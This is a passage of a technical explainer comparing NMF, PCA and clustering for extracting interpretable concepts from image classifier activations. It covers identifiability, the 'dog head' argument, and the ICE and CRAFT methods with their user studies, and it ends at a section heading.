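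Ding and colleagues prove that NMF with orthogonal codes is identical to K-means, but the last step of the proof assumes that every strength is 0 or 1. *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* (Pompili, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) shows that without this assumption, NMF with orthogonal codes is a different kind of clustering. It assigns each activation to the atom at the smallest angle to it, whatever the activation's length, but gives longer activations more weight when it updates the atoms. It matches K-means only if all members of a cluster have the same strength.

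The difference between NMF with orthogonal codes and k-means matters for concepts because a concept can be weak in one image and strong in another. Suppose two concepts have unit-length directions 60° apart, and each appears once at strength 1 and once at strength 4. NMF with orthogonal codes groups the four samples by concept with no error. K-means with two centres has a squared error of 9 for that grouping, but only 7.7 if one strong sample has its own cluster and the other three samples share the second. The best k-means solution therefore mixes the concepts.

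Fel and colleagues state that adding an orthogonality constraint to NMF yields K-means, but their formula applies the constraint to the dictionary, while both papers above apply it to the codes. In the 60-degree example, the constraint gives the right answer when applied to the codes and the wrong one when applied to the dictionary.

Ding and colleagues also argue that ordinary NMF keeps its codes approximately orthogonal, and so acts as a soft form of clustering. This may explain why their atoms looked like whole faces, but NMF codes aren't always close to orthogonal. The 90-degree solution above fits perfectly, yet the two columns of its code, (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.87), have a cosine of 0.45.

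### When there is only one answer

Donoho and Stodden ask when NMF is identifiable. They first show that it has many solutions if every entry of the data is strictly positive. For instance, if there are as many atoms as units, the units form a valid dictionary. Adding the same small amount to every entry of those atoms gives another valid dictionary, because the cone generated by the new atoms is only slightly narrower and still contains all the data.

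This affects how one should prepare activations. Averaging activations over a 7 × 7 grid after a ReLU gives zero only if all 49 are zero. Averaged activations therefore have fewer zeros than activations from separate positions, and probably allow more alternative dictionaries.

Zeros in the activations do not guarantee a unique NMF, though. Gillis gives an example with the four activations (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact NMF uses the first three as atoms and describes the fourth as half the sum of those three. Another uses the three individual units. The two dictionaries would lead an analyst to different concepts.

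Donoho and Stodden's positive result concerns images composed of parts that can each take several positions. It has two main conditions:

- **Separability.** Every part in every position has at least one pixel that belongs to it alone.
- **Complete sampling.** The dataset contains every combination of positions.

Under these conditions, only one NMF with the right number of atoms exists, and its atoms are the true parts. For example, the private pixel of a raised left arm is zero in every image where the arm is in another position, so no atom used in those images can contain that pixel. Because the dataset includes all the combinations, enough of these restrictions apply to exclude every other cone.

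They tested this with 256 pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions. The torso never changes, which breaks the second condition, and faint copies of it appeared in several atoms. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025) found in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* that the random starting point determines how NMF divides the torso among the atoms.

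Network activations seem unlikely to satisfy either condition fully. Separability would require every concept to have its own unit, but Fong and Vedaldi found many filters that served several unrelated concepts. The 60-degree example fails separability because the first concept uses only the first unit, which the second concept also uses. Complete sampling would require images with a dog's ears without its fur.

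Later work uses "separability" for a different condition, that every atom must appear alone in at least one sample. Gillis notes that this makes no sense for photographs of faces, since none of them shows only a nose. The condition is more plausible for small regions of an image, which may contain nothing but fur.

Such pure samples don't make ordinary NMF identifiable. The 60-degree example has one for each concept, and still allows a range of solutions. They help only if the method also requires the atoms to be samples from the data. The task is then to find the samples at the edges of the data's own cone, and a simple algorithm does this:

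1. Scale the activations so that the entries of each one add up to 1.
2. Select the longest activation as an atom.
3. Remove from every activation its component along the selected one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k atoms.

In the example, this returns the two true directions. Gillis describes related methods with proven limits on how far moderate noise can shift the result.

### How hard it is to find the best factorisation

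PCA has an efficient algorithm guaranteed to find the smallest possible error, but NMF in general does not. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case in time bounded by a power of the matrix's size would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

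In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) gave an algorithm that solves exact NMF in polynomial time when the number of atoms, k, is fixed. They also showed that the running time must grow steeply with k, unless a standard hard problem in logic is easier than computer scientists believe. Gillis thinks this approach requires too much computation for real data.

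Activations never fit exactly, however, so the relevant problem is to find the best approximation. With one atom, this is easy, because the first component of an SVD of non-negative data can always be chosen non-negative. Vandaele (2026), in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that the problem is NP-hard with just two atoms, even when the entries are whole numbers of modest size. Colbrook had posted an AI-generated proof of NP-hardness a month earlier. The two-atom problem is still easy when the best approximation from two SVD components has no negative entries, because it is then also the best NMF approximation.

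In practice, people use alternating algorithms and accept a local optimum. At best, these algorithms are guaranteed to reach a point that satisfies the conditions on u and g, and different random starts may lead to different points. People therefore usually run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the smallest error.

This seems to be less of a problem in practice than in theory. Lu and colleagues compared different algorithms in about 400 experiments on text, images, audio and artificial data. When the algorithms reached similar errors, their solutions were equivalent in about 99% of the experiments. But Lu and colleagues count two solutions as equivalent if one is a rotation of the other, and a rotation generally turns each atom into a blend of several. Their result shows that the algorithms produce the same reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence that they find the same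 concepts.

The choice of k, the number of atoms, may matter more for the atoms. Khalafyan and colleagues estimated a suitable k from how well the atoms predict individual pixels, and got 26 for 400 photographs of 40 people. When k was close to their estimates, the atoms changed little between random starts or with noise added to the images.

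## Features that every example of a class shares

Fel and colleagues argue that PCA may overlook a concept because it appears in every image. Their example is the head of a dog:

1. PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them.
2. A feature that has the same strength in every activation adds no variance.
3. Every image of a dog shows its head.
4. PCA on dog images may therefore fail to report the head as a concept.

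The first two steps are correct, but the third doesn't quite connect to them. The third step is that the head is always present, but the second requires its strength to be constant. A head can fill one photograph and be small or half hidden in another, and the units that detect it will probably respond differently to the two photographs.

Where the argument holds, the omission is serious, because a feature that is equally strong in every example of a dog may be what distinguishes dogs from everything else.

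### Head, grass and snow

Suppose a layer has one unit each for head, grass and snow. Whole photographs of dogs give the activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) equally often. Crops that show only one of the three features give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) equally often.

| Method | Whole photographs | Single-part crops |
|---|---|---|
| Centred PCA | Grass minus snow | Two tied contrasts with arbitrary axes |
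| Uncentred SVD | (2, 1, 1)/√6, then grass minus snow | Three tied directions with arbitrary axes |
| NMF | With two atoms, the two whole photographs | With three atoms, head, grass and snow |

For whole photographs, the mean is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which vary only along (0, 1, −1)/√2. This direction contrasts grass with snow and has no head component, as expected.

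A small change to the data reverses the result. If the head's strength is 0.5 in half of the photographs and 1.5 in the others, regardless of the background, its variance is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for grass minus snow. PCA then returns exactly (1, 0, 0) as its second component. The argument therefore applies to features with nearly constant strength, not to every feature that is always present.

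An uncentred SVD does not subtract the mean and finds the directions with the largest average squared strength. Its first direction, (2, 1, 1)/√6, is 35 degrees away from the head direction because it also includes both backgrounds. The weight on each background depends on how common that background is. If three quarters of the photographs show grass, the first direction becomes proportional to (1, 0.82, 0.18).

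NMF with two atoms doesn't isolate the head either. Its only exact solution is (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Gillis and Rajkó (2022) state in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that a two-atom NMF is unique exactly when each atom has a unit that the other lacks and each appears without the other in at least one activation. The two photographs meet both conditions, so more random starts or a better algorithm wouldn't isolate the head.

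### Adding a third atom

A third atom makes room for the head, but NMF need not use it that way. For any t between 0 and 1, the atoms

(t, 1, 0), (t, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0)

rebuild both photographs exactly. The grass photograph is the first atom plus 1 − t times the third. At t = 0 the atoms are the three parts. At t = 1 two of them are whole photographs and the third is unused. Sparse codes favour t = 1, where each photograph needs only one atom, while sparse atoms favour t = 0.

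This ambiguity arises whenever one atom is active in every activation. Let the columns u_h and u_g hold the strengths of the head and grass atoms, v_h and v_g. For any number ε,

u_h v_hᵀ + u_g v_gᵀ = (u_h − εu_g)v_hᵀ + u_g(v_g + εv_h)ᵀ.

The right-hand side moves a little of the head's strength from every grass photograph into the grass atom. Because the head is active wherever grass is, no strength becomes negative if ε is small enough. Gillis and Rajkó use this argument to show that an NMF can't be unique if one atom is active everywhere another is.

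Individual atoms can still be unique. Suppose we add a photograph of a dog against a plain background, (1, 0, 0). Any atom that helps rebuild it must be zero for both grass and snow, so every exact NMF now contains the head as an atom. The grass and snow atoms can still include some of the head. The new photograph doesn't help centred PCA, because the head's strength is still 1 in every photograph.

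Experiments with the stick-figure pictures from the previous section show the same problem, with the torso in place of the head. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) analyses a simplified version with two limbs, three positions for each, and one pixel that is always on. NMF can give any share t of that pixel to one limb's atoms and the remaining 1 − t to the other's. Without the constant pixel, the solution is unique.

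Adding more atoms didn't solve this in practice. The full set of pictures has an exact factorisation with 17 atoms, one for the torso and 16 for the limb positions. But Khalafyan and colleagues found that NMF with 17 atoms still spread the torso over the limbs, and that weak noise disrupted even a partial recovery of the torso. In *Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024), even 50 atoms still mixed limbs with torso, and more than one atom represented the same leg.

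An additional constraint did help. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) compared several methods on these pictures with eight atoms. Ordinary and sparse NMF both combined parts, and only the two underapproximation methods, which don't allow the reconstruction to exceed the data at any entry, separated them. To see why this can work, suppose dogs appear equally often on grass, snow and sand, and we extract one atom at a time. An atom that includes grass can help rebuild only a third of the photographs, while one with just the head can help rebuild all of them, so the head reduces the error most and comes first.

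### Cropping changes the answer

With single-part crops, the only exact solution for three-atom NMF is the three parts. This follows from a theorem that Gillis and Rajkó review, because each part has its own unit and appears alone in at least one crop.

PCA does not recover the individual parts. The three centred activations form an equilateral triangle, so their variance is the same in every direction of the triangle's plane. Head versus background and grass versus snow are one valid pair of axes, but any rotation of them within the plane is equally valid. If half of the crops show the head and a quarter show each background, the variances along these two axes differ, and PCA returns exactly those two contrasts. The uncentred SVD then returns the head as its first direction, but grass and snow have equal singular values, so it cannot separate them uniquely.

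Whether a method recovers a dog's head as a separate concept depends on the sampling as well as on the constraint. With the same dogs and the same non-negativity constraint, NMF combines the head with the rest of the photograph when applied to activations from whole photographs, but separates it when applied to activations from crops. This is because some crops leave out the head and others contain only the head.

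Cropping the images also removes the third step of the dog-head argument, because the head no longer appears in every row. The step also fails when each position in a layer's grid has its own row. Fel and colleagues used 16,000 images per class in their comparison of methods, but ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so these were presumably crops. If so, the dog-head argument may explain little of PCA's results in that comparison.

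### What centring removes

In the example with whole photographs, the head disappears because of centring, not orthogonality. K-means doesn't require orthogonal atoms, yet its two atoms on the centred activations, (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), also contain no head. Gordon and colleagues centre the image embeddings for both their PCA and K-means baselines, so both would miss a constant feature.

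NMF can miss the head in a similar way. Benson and colleagues wanted to apply NMF to embeddings with negative entries, so they first subtracted each dimension's minimum. For the dog photographs, that minimum is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so NMF finds grass and snow but not the head.

PCA's reconstructions still include the dog head, because PCA keeps the shared part in the mean and adds the mean back to every reconstruction. The grass photograph, for example, becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5) + (0, 0.5, −0.5). But PCA doesn't give us a separate concept for the head. Even if an analyst lists the mean as an extra concept, that concept is an average dog photograph, which contains grass and snow as well as the head.

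Leaving out the centring usually gives little more than the mean. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, examine the common belief that the first uncentred direction is the mean direction. Their bound implies that the angle θ between the two satisfies

sin²θ ≤ (largest variance − smallest variance) / ‖μ‖²,

where μ is the mean activation and the variances are those of the centred data. If the squared length of the mean is 100 times the difference in variances, the angle is less than 6 degrees. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) also reports that the two directions almost coincide in practice.

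Comparing the dog photographs with other images works better. If photographs without dogs have the same backgrounds, their mean is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting this from the mean of the dog photographs gives (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the head. However, someone must choose a suitable comparison group, much as for a CAV.

Research on *steering*, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, provides evidence on real data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start with pairs of responses, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. If the activations in every pair differ by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector, while the first principal component of the differences is undefined because the differences don't vary. In tests with a Llama chat model, the mean difference gave higher accuracy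 than the first principal component for all seven behaviours, including refusing requests (90% against 64%).

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids the problem by multiplying each difference by 1 or −1 at random before applying PCA. A constant difference then points one way in about half of the pairs and the opposite way in the rest, so it has variance. On average, this has the same effect as not centring. Random sign flipping works well for pairs because subtraction has already removed what the two responses share. If it were applied to whole dog photographs, PCA would return (2, 1, 1)/√6 again.

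NMF can also estimate the shared part separately. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) suggests adding an offset, which is an extra atom with the same strength in every row, and penalising only the other atoms. With a small penalty, the objective for the dog photographs is lowest when the offset contains the head and the other atoms are grass and snow. This recovers all three parts without any crops. But if every photograph also showed the same amount of fur, the offset would contain both head and fur, and no method could separate them using these activations alone.

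### Activations that bunch together by class

In late layers, networks tend to cluster the activations of each class, which makes the classes easier to separate. Fel and colleagues' second argument is that orthogonal axes may therefore be unsuitable for describing the activations within one class.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied image classifiers on seven datasets as training continued after the error had reached almost zero. The variation of last-layer activations within each class shrank towards zero. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. Papyan and colleagues call this *neural collapse*.

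Clustering alone doesn't make orthogonal axes unsuitable, because we can't infer the angles between the concepts in a cluster from the cluster's size. If we scale every activation's offset from the class mean to a tenth, the variances fall to a hundredth of their previous values, but the principal components stay the same.

Clustering makes the dog-head argument stronger, because the mean accounts for more of each activation. In a complete collapse, all dogs would have the same activation, and neither PCA nor NMF could divide it into parts. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* that practical networks typically don't reach complete collapse.

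The variation that remains within a class can also be informative, so low variance is not a good reason to ignore it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network only on the merged labels. Its activations collapsed into five clusters. Yang and colleagues then split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier identified the original classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on them directly.

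### Pooling several classes

Another reply to the dog-head argument is to analyse several classes together, so that the head is present in some images and absent from others. Papyan and colleagues use a standard identity that shows what this adds:

total covariance = between-class covariance + within-class covariance.

PCA on one class captures only the variation within that class. Suppose we pool the dog photographs with an equal number of empty landscapes, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The variance within classes is still 0.5 along grass minus snow, and the difference between classes adds 0.25 along the head, so PCA now returns both directions exactly.

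This works neatly only because the landscapes have no distinctive feature. If the other class were cars, with a unit for wheels, the between-class direction would be head minus wheels, and PCA would again return a contrast.

With many classes, PCA can find the subspace that the class means span, but its axes within that subspace are arbitrary if the between-class variance is equal in every direction. This happens when the classes are the same size and their means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as in neural collapse. Fel and colleagues mention in passing that the limitation they describe could be of interest when studying all classes at once. Orthogonality is a better approximation with more classes, since the cosine between two class means approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which is −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000. But the variances are still equal, so PCA's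 axes remain arbitrary.

Some later work, such as *ConSim* (2025), extracts one dictionary for a whole classification task instead of one per class. *ConSim* includes PCA, SVD and NMF among its methods.

### Three meanings of "shared"

A concept can be shared in three different senses:

- **By all examples of a class.** Every photograph of a dog shows a head. Centred PCA on dogs alone misses it if its strength is constant.
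- **By several classes.** Photographs of dogs and of cows may both include grass, even if many of each don't. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) addresses this case by separating components common to several data matrices from those specific to one.
- **By repeated extractions.** Different samples or random starts produce the same atom. This describes the agreement between dictionaries, and doesn't require the concept to be common in the images.

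The first sense is easy to confuse with the last because Fel and colleagues call the dog's head a "stable" concept and also use stability for agreement between extractions. In the example with whole photographs, centred PCA returns grass minus snow for every sample that includes both backgrounds, so it is perfectly stable across those samples even though it always misses the head. Three-atom NMF can represent the head separately, but different starting points may give different values of t. The dog-head argument therefore can't explain why PCA scored poorly on stability in Fel and colleagues' experiments. Near-ties between variances are a more plausible cause.

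## How ICE compares PCA, clustering and NMF

Zhang and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF in the ICE paper, *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors*, which they posted in 2020 and published at the AAAI conference in 2021. The classifiers they tested are now old, but people still cite the comparison. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for example, uses it to support the view that NMF gives more interpretable concepts than PCA despite reconstructing activations less accurately.

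### From a feature map to concepts and back

ICE extracts concepts for one class at a time:

1. Run images of the class through the network and keep the last feature map, which is the grid of activations from the final convolutional layer.
2. Treat every grid position as a row, and stack the rows from all the images to form A.
3. Factorise A with k atoms, using PCA, K-means or NMF.
4. Arrange the code back into grids. Each image now has k small maps, which show how strong each concept is at each position.
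5. Average each map to get one score per concept for the whole image.
6. Multiply the codes by the atoms to rebuild the feature map, and run the rest of the network on it.

The last step is why ICE has "invertible" in its name. For a new image, ICE keeps the atoms fixed and computes only the code.

To show people what a concept is, ICE displays its prototypes, the five images with the highest scores. According to *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022), ICE marks the relevant regions by rescaling the concept's map to run from 0 to 1 and highlighting the positions above 0.5.

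### Why a concept's weight is constant

A concept's weight measures how much it raises or lowers the score of a class. In general this depends on the image, because later layers are nonlinear. But after its last feature map, ResNet50 only averages over the grid positions and applies a linear layer. If ā is an image's average activation, w the linear layer's weights for the class and b a constant, the class score is

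y = w·ā + b.

Each activation is a combination of atoms plus a residual that the dictionary fails to capture. Averaging over the positions gives ā = ū₁v₁ + … + ūₖvₖ + r̄, where ūⱼ is the image's score for concept j and r̄ is the average residual. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = ū₁(w·v₁) + … + ūₖ(w·vₖ) + w·r̄ + b.

The weight of concept j is w·vⱼ, which doesn't depend on the image, so the k weights describe the class as a whole. Multiplying them by one image's concept scores explains the prediction for that image. PCA adds one more constant, the inner product of w with the subtracted mean.

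Suppose an image has two positions with activations (6, 1, 4) and (2, 0, 1), and the atoms are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The codes are (3, 1) and (1, 0), which average to concept scores of 2 and 0.5. If w is (1, −2, 0.5) and b is 0, the concept weights are 2.5 and −1.5, and the class score is 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. Applying w directly to the average activation, (4, 0.5, 2.5), gives the same score. The second concept weight is negative, so an NMF concept can lower a class score even though the atoms and codes have no negative entries.

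If another ReLU came between the feature map and the output, a concept's effect would vary from image to image, and a single weight could only be an average of those effects.

### How well the reconstructions preserve predictions

*Fidelity* is how little the network's output changes when reconstructions replace the activations. Zhang and colleagues measured it both as the share of images whose top class stays the same and as the relative error in the score of the correct class, |y − ŷ| / |y|, where y is the score before the replacement and ŷ is the score after it.

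Both measures differ from reconstruction error. By the formula above, the error in the class score is w·r̄, so a large residual has no effect on the score if it is orthogonal to w or if the errors at different positions cancel out, while even a small residual along w can change the score a lot.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet50 on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA had the best fidelity. NMF was close behind with few concepts but fell further behind as the number grew. K-means was worst, as expected, since it replaces each activation with a single centre.

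PCA's lead over NMF fits the Eckart–Young theorem, but PCA also has the mean as an extra vector that doesn't count towards k. A small example shows how much this extra vector and negative strengths can help. The activations (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) are the corners of a square, so PCA can rebuild all four exactly from the mean (the square's centre) and two atoms. NMF needs four atoms because it can't subtract anything to get from the centre to a corner. As before, the right angles between PCA's atoms don't affect the error.

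ICE's fidelity measures can't detect wrong concept weights, because the reconstruction uses only the codes and the atoms. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) showed this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They built a perfect explanation of a classifier from its own final-layer weights, then replaced the concepts' weights with random numbers. ICE's measures still gave perfect fidelity, with 100% agreement on the top class and no error in the class score. This is a serious flaw for comparing methods that estimate weights in different ways, but it matters less for ICE at the last layer, where the weights follow from the formula.

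ICE's measures also leave out the other classes. Kumar and Ahuja therefore calculated every class's score from its concepts and their weights, without the residual, and compared the resulting probabilities with the network's. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With five concepts per class on a collection of everyday objects, ICE kept the same top class for 98.9% of images, but the difference in probabilities was 0.628, compared with 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder.

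Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for such results. ICE learns each class's atoms only from images of that class, so they describe images of other classes poorly. ICE also relies on the residual to match the network's scores, and a residual can't be shown to people as a concept. Kumar and Ahuja did not test PCA as a separate condition, so their benchmark doesn't show whether PCA would still outperform NMF on a stricter measure.

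*FACE* provides more evidence that a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better fidelity. Its method adds a penalty to NMF for changing the network's predicted probabilities. With 25 concepts per class on ImageNet and a ResNet-34 classifier, its squared error was 0.497, compared with 0.296 for ICE. But its predictions were closer to the network's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero when two sets of probabilities are identical) of 0.220, compared with 0.359 for ICE. Both methods use non-negative atoms and codes, so the difference came from what they optimised, not from the sign constraint.

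A concept can look different from one image to the next even when fidelity is high. *Coherentice* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends ICE with a separate measure of concept consistency.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 participants to test whether the concepts made sense to people. They extracted 10 concepts per class and showed the five with the largest weights, each with five prototypes. Participants then had to match an image to one of the five concepts, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The experiment had three settings:

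| Setting | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Second | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Third | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings but significantly better than K-means in only one. PCA's accuracy was well above chance, so people could recognise something in its components.

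Participants also rated their confidence and the quality of the explanations, but these ratings mostly didn't differ between methods, even where accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points. People apparently didn't notice that PCA's concepts were harder to use, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone.

The case for NMF over clustering is therefore much weaker than the case for NMF over PCA. K-means directions also did well in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), where they scored higher than the layer's individual units on a computed index of interpretability.

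If people can match an image to a concept, the concept is recognisable, but they may not understand the classifier. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, called such matching tasks an oversimplification and tried a harder one. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, and trained a classifier that relied mostly on leg position, less on the animal's colour, and less still on block shape. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

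People who saw concepts displayed as in ICE were right only about 32% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A second group, which saw 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score and no explanation, was right 80.8% of the time. The concepts seem to have misled people. For example, only 18.6% of the first group correctly said that the background was irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of the second.

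The study by Sixt and colleagues is strong evidence against ICE's display, but not against NMF. The classifier had negative activations, so they used a factorisation with no sign constraint. Squared error alone doesn't determine the atoms, so there was little reason to expect meaningful ones. The five components they showed also correlated only weakly with the classifier's score, at 0.21 to 0.34. One problem would remain with NMF, however. An animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same part of the picture, so people can't tell which of them matters when that part is highlighted.

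Mutahar and Miller kept ICE's NMF concepts and changed how the explanation combined them. Seventy participants predicted which of four bird species a ResNet50 classifier would choose. Half saw a list of concepts and weights for each species, as in ICE, and the other half saw a decision tree that branched on whether the image resembled a given concept. The tree group was right 74.7% of the time, and the list group 62.8%.

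Averaged over different numbers of concepts and species, the tree agreed with the classifier on 78.7% of images, compared with 88.9% for the weighted list. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the tree, even though it was less faithful to the classifier. Both groups saw concepts from the same extraction method, so presentation alone can have a sizeable effect on people's accuracy.

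### Did orthogonality cause PCA's low scores?

PCA differs from NMF in at least three ways: its atoms are orthogonal, it allows negative numbers, and it centres the data. K-means is like NMF in all three respects here, and it also beat PCA in every setting, by 28.5, 4.8 and 21.6 percentage points. Any of the three differences could explain this pattern, so we can't conclude from the experiment that orthogonality was responsible. Zhang and colleagues discuss PCA's bias term and its negative directions when they explain the difference in results.

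The dog-head argument from the previous section probably doesn't explain PCA's scores, because it fails when every grid position has its own row, as it does in ICE.

The way ICE displays concepts may have put PCA at a disadvantage, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this. ICE shows people prototypes, the images with the highest scores for a concept, so they see only the positive end of a PCA component. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) treats the positive and negative ends as opposite concepts, with zero standing for the mean activation. NMF scores are never negative, so prototypes do not leave out an opposite end.

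The earlier atom (1, −1)/√2 contrasts fur with wheels. Its prototypes would show fur and never wheels, because the images with wheels have the lowest scores. The atom's sign is arbitrary, since multiplying both the atom and its strengths by −1 leaves the reconstruction and the fidelity unchanged. But the prototypes would then show wheels, so people would see a different concept.

The highlighting may cause a similar problem. If an NMF concept's strengths run from 0 to 2, rescaling them and applying the threshold of 0.5 highlights the positions with strengths above 1. If a PCA component's strengths run from −4 to 2, the same rule highlights everything above −1, including positions where the component is at or slightly below its average level. The highlighted region could therefore cover much more than the feature the prototypes share.

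An easy remedy is to split each component into two concepts, one for each end. *BrainExplore* (2025), which looks for interpretable patterns in brain scans, does this for PCA before evaluating its components, and leaves NMF components as they are. Adding this condition to ICE's experiment would show how much of PCA's disadvantage came from the way its components were displayed. If the split components did as well as NMF, orthogonality would not be the problem. An uncentred SVD would test the effect of centring, and NMF with orthogonal atoms would test orthogonality without negative numbers.

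Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, provide some evidence on orthogonal directions without this flaw in the display. They averaged the activations of an Inception V3 classifier over each image, applied an SVD, and ranked the singular vectors by how strongly they affected the prediction for a class. The top directions for "zebra" and "bubble" each corresponded to a single concept, but the top direction for "police van" responded to both vehicle parts and dogs' paws.

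Both concepts had high strengths at the same end of that direction, so splitting it into a positive and a negative end would not have separated them. Graziani and colleagues instead clustered the images with the highest strengths and used the cluster means as new concept vectors, one for the police logo and one for dog fur. These vectors are not guaranteed to be orthogonal. Graziani and colleagues had initially assumed that concept vectors should be, but they added the clustering step because networks can represent more features than they have units. Thirty people evaluated the resulting concepts and found most of them easy to understand. The paper's examples suggest that some orthogonal directions are interpretable without clustering, while others blend unrelated concepts. Without an NMF dictionary for the same layer, we can't tell whether NMF would have blended fewer.

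## How CRAFT factorises image crops

ICE applies NMF to the activations at separate grid positions. CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, applies it to image crops instead. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also introduced a way to split unclear concepts, a different measure of importance, and heatmaps that show where a concept appears. The basic procedure works on one class at a time:

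1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut random crops from them and resize each crop to the network's input size.
3. Record each crop's activations at a layer where they are non-negative, and average them over the grid. Each crop gives one row of A.
4. Factorise A with NMF. Fel, Picard and colleagues used 25 atoms.
5. To code a new image, keep the atoms fixed and find its strengths by non-negative least squares.

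People interpret a concept by looking at the crops where it is strongest. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow.

### Crops as a sampling choice

ACE also feeds pieces of images to the network, but it cuts out irregular segments and fills the area around them with a constant value, which can itself affect the activations. Rectangular crops need no filling, and Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that such crops suit modern networks, which are trained on many crops.

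Crops also contain different combinations of parts, which helps NMF separate parts that appear together in every whole photograph. NMF can still separate them after averaging over a crop, because the average is a non-negative combination of the parts' activations. If half of a crop's positions show fur and half show grass, its average activation is half the fur activation plus half the grass activation.

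The size of the crops limits which concepts CRAFT can find. *FACE* follows CRAFT's approach with a sliding window of 64 × 64 pixels, which covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. No such crop can show the outline of a dog that fills the photograph. Resizing the crop to 224 × 224 also magnifies it 3.5 times, so the network may respond to the dog's fur differently than it does in the full image. The atoms therefore describe enlarged patches and may fit whole images less well.

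### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Late layers bring the activations of a class together, so one atom may combine things that people would name separately. CRAFT's remedy is to go back to an earlier layer:

1. Choose a concept that is hard to understand.
2. Keep the 10% of crops with the highest strengths for it.
3. Record these crops' activations at an earlier layer and run NMF again.

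The new atoms are sub-concepts, and the analyst can split them in the same way. Each split keeps only a tenth of the crops, so 10,000 become 1,000 and then 100. The analyst also has to decide which concepts are unclear and which layer to use next.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lay people improved from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was significant (p = 0.043).

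In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the original concept's crops or the sub-concept's. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crop will usually look more like a small set of similar crops than the larger set containing them. Any sensible way of dividing the larger set might therefore have produced a similar result.

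It is also unclear whether splitting a concept requires an earlier layer. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, had already applied NMF to the grid positions of a convolutional layer and found that adding atoms at the same layer splits concepts. In photographs of a gymnast, a single atom covered most of her body. Two atoms separated her midsection from her limbs, and three separated her arms from her legs. Comparing CRAFT's sub-concepts with a larger dictionary from the original layer would show how much the earlier layer contributes.

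### Importance from random changes

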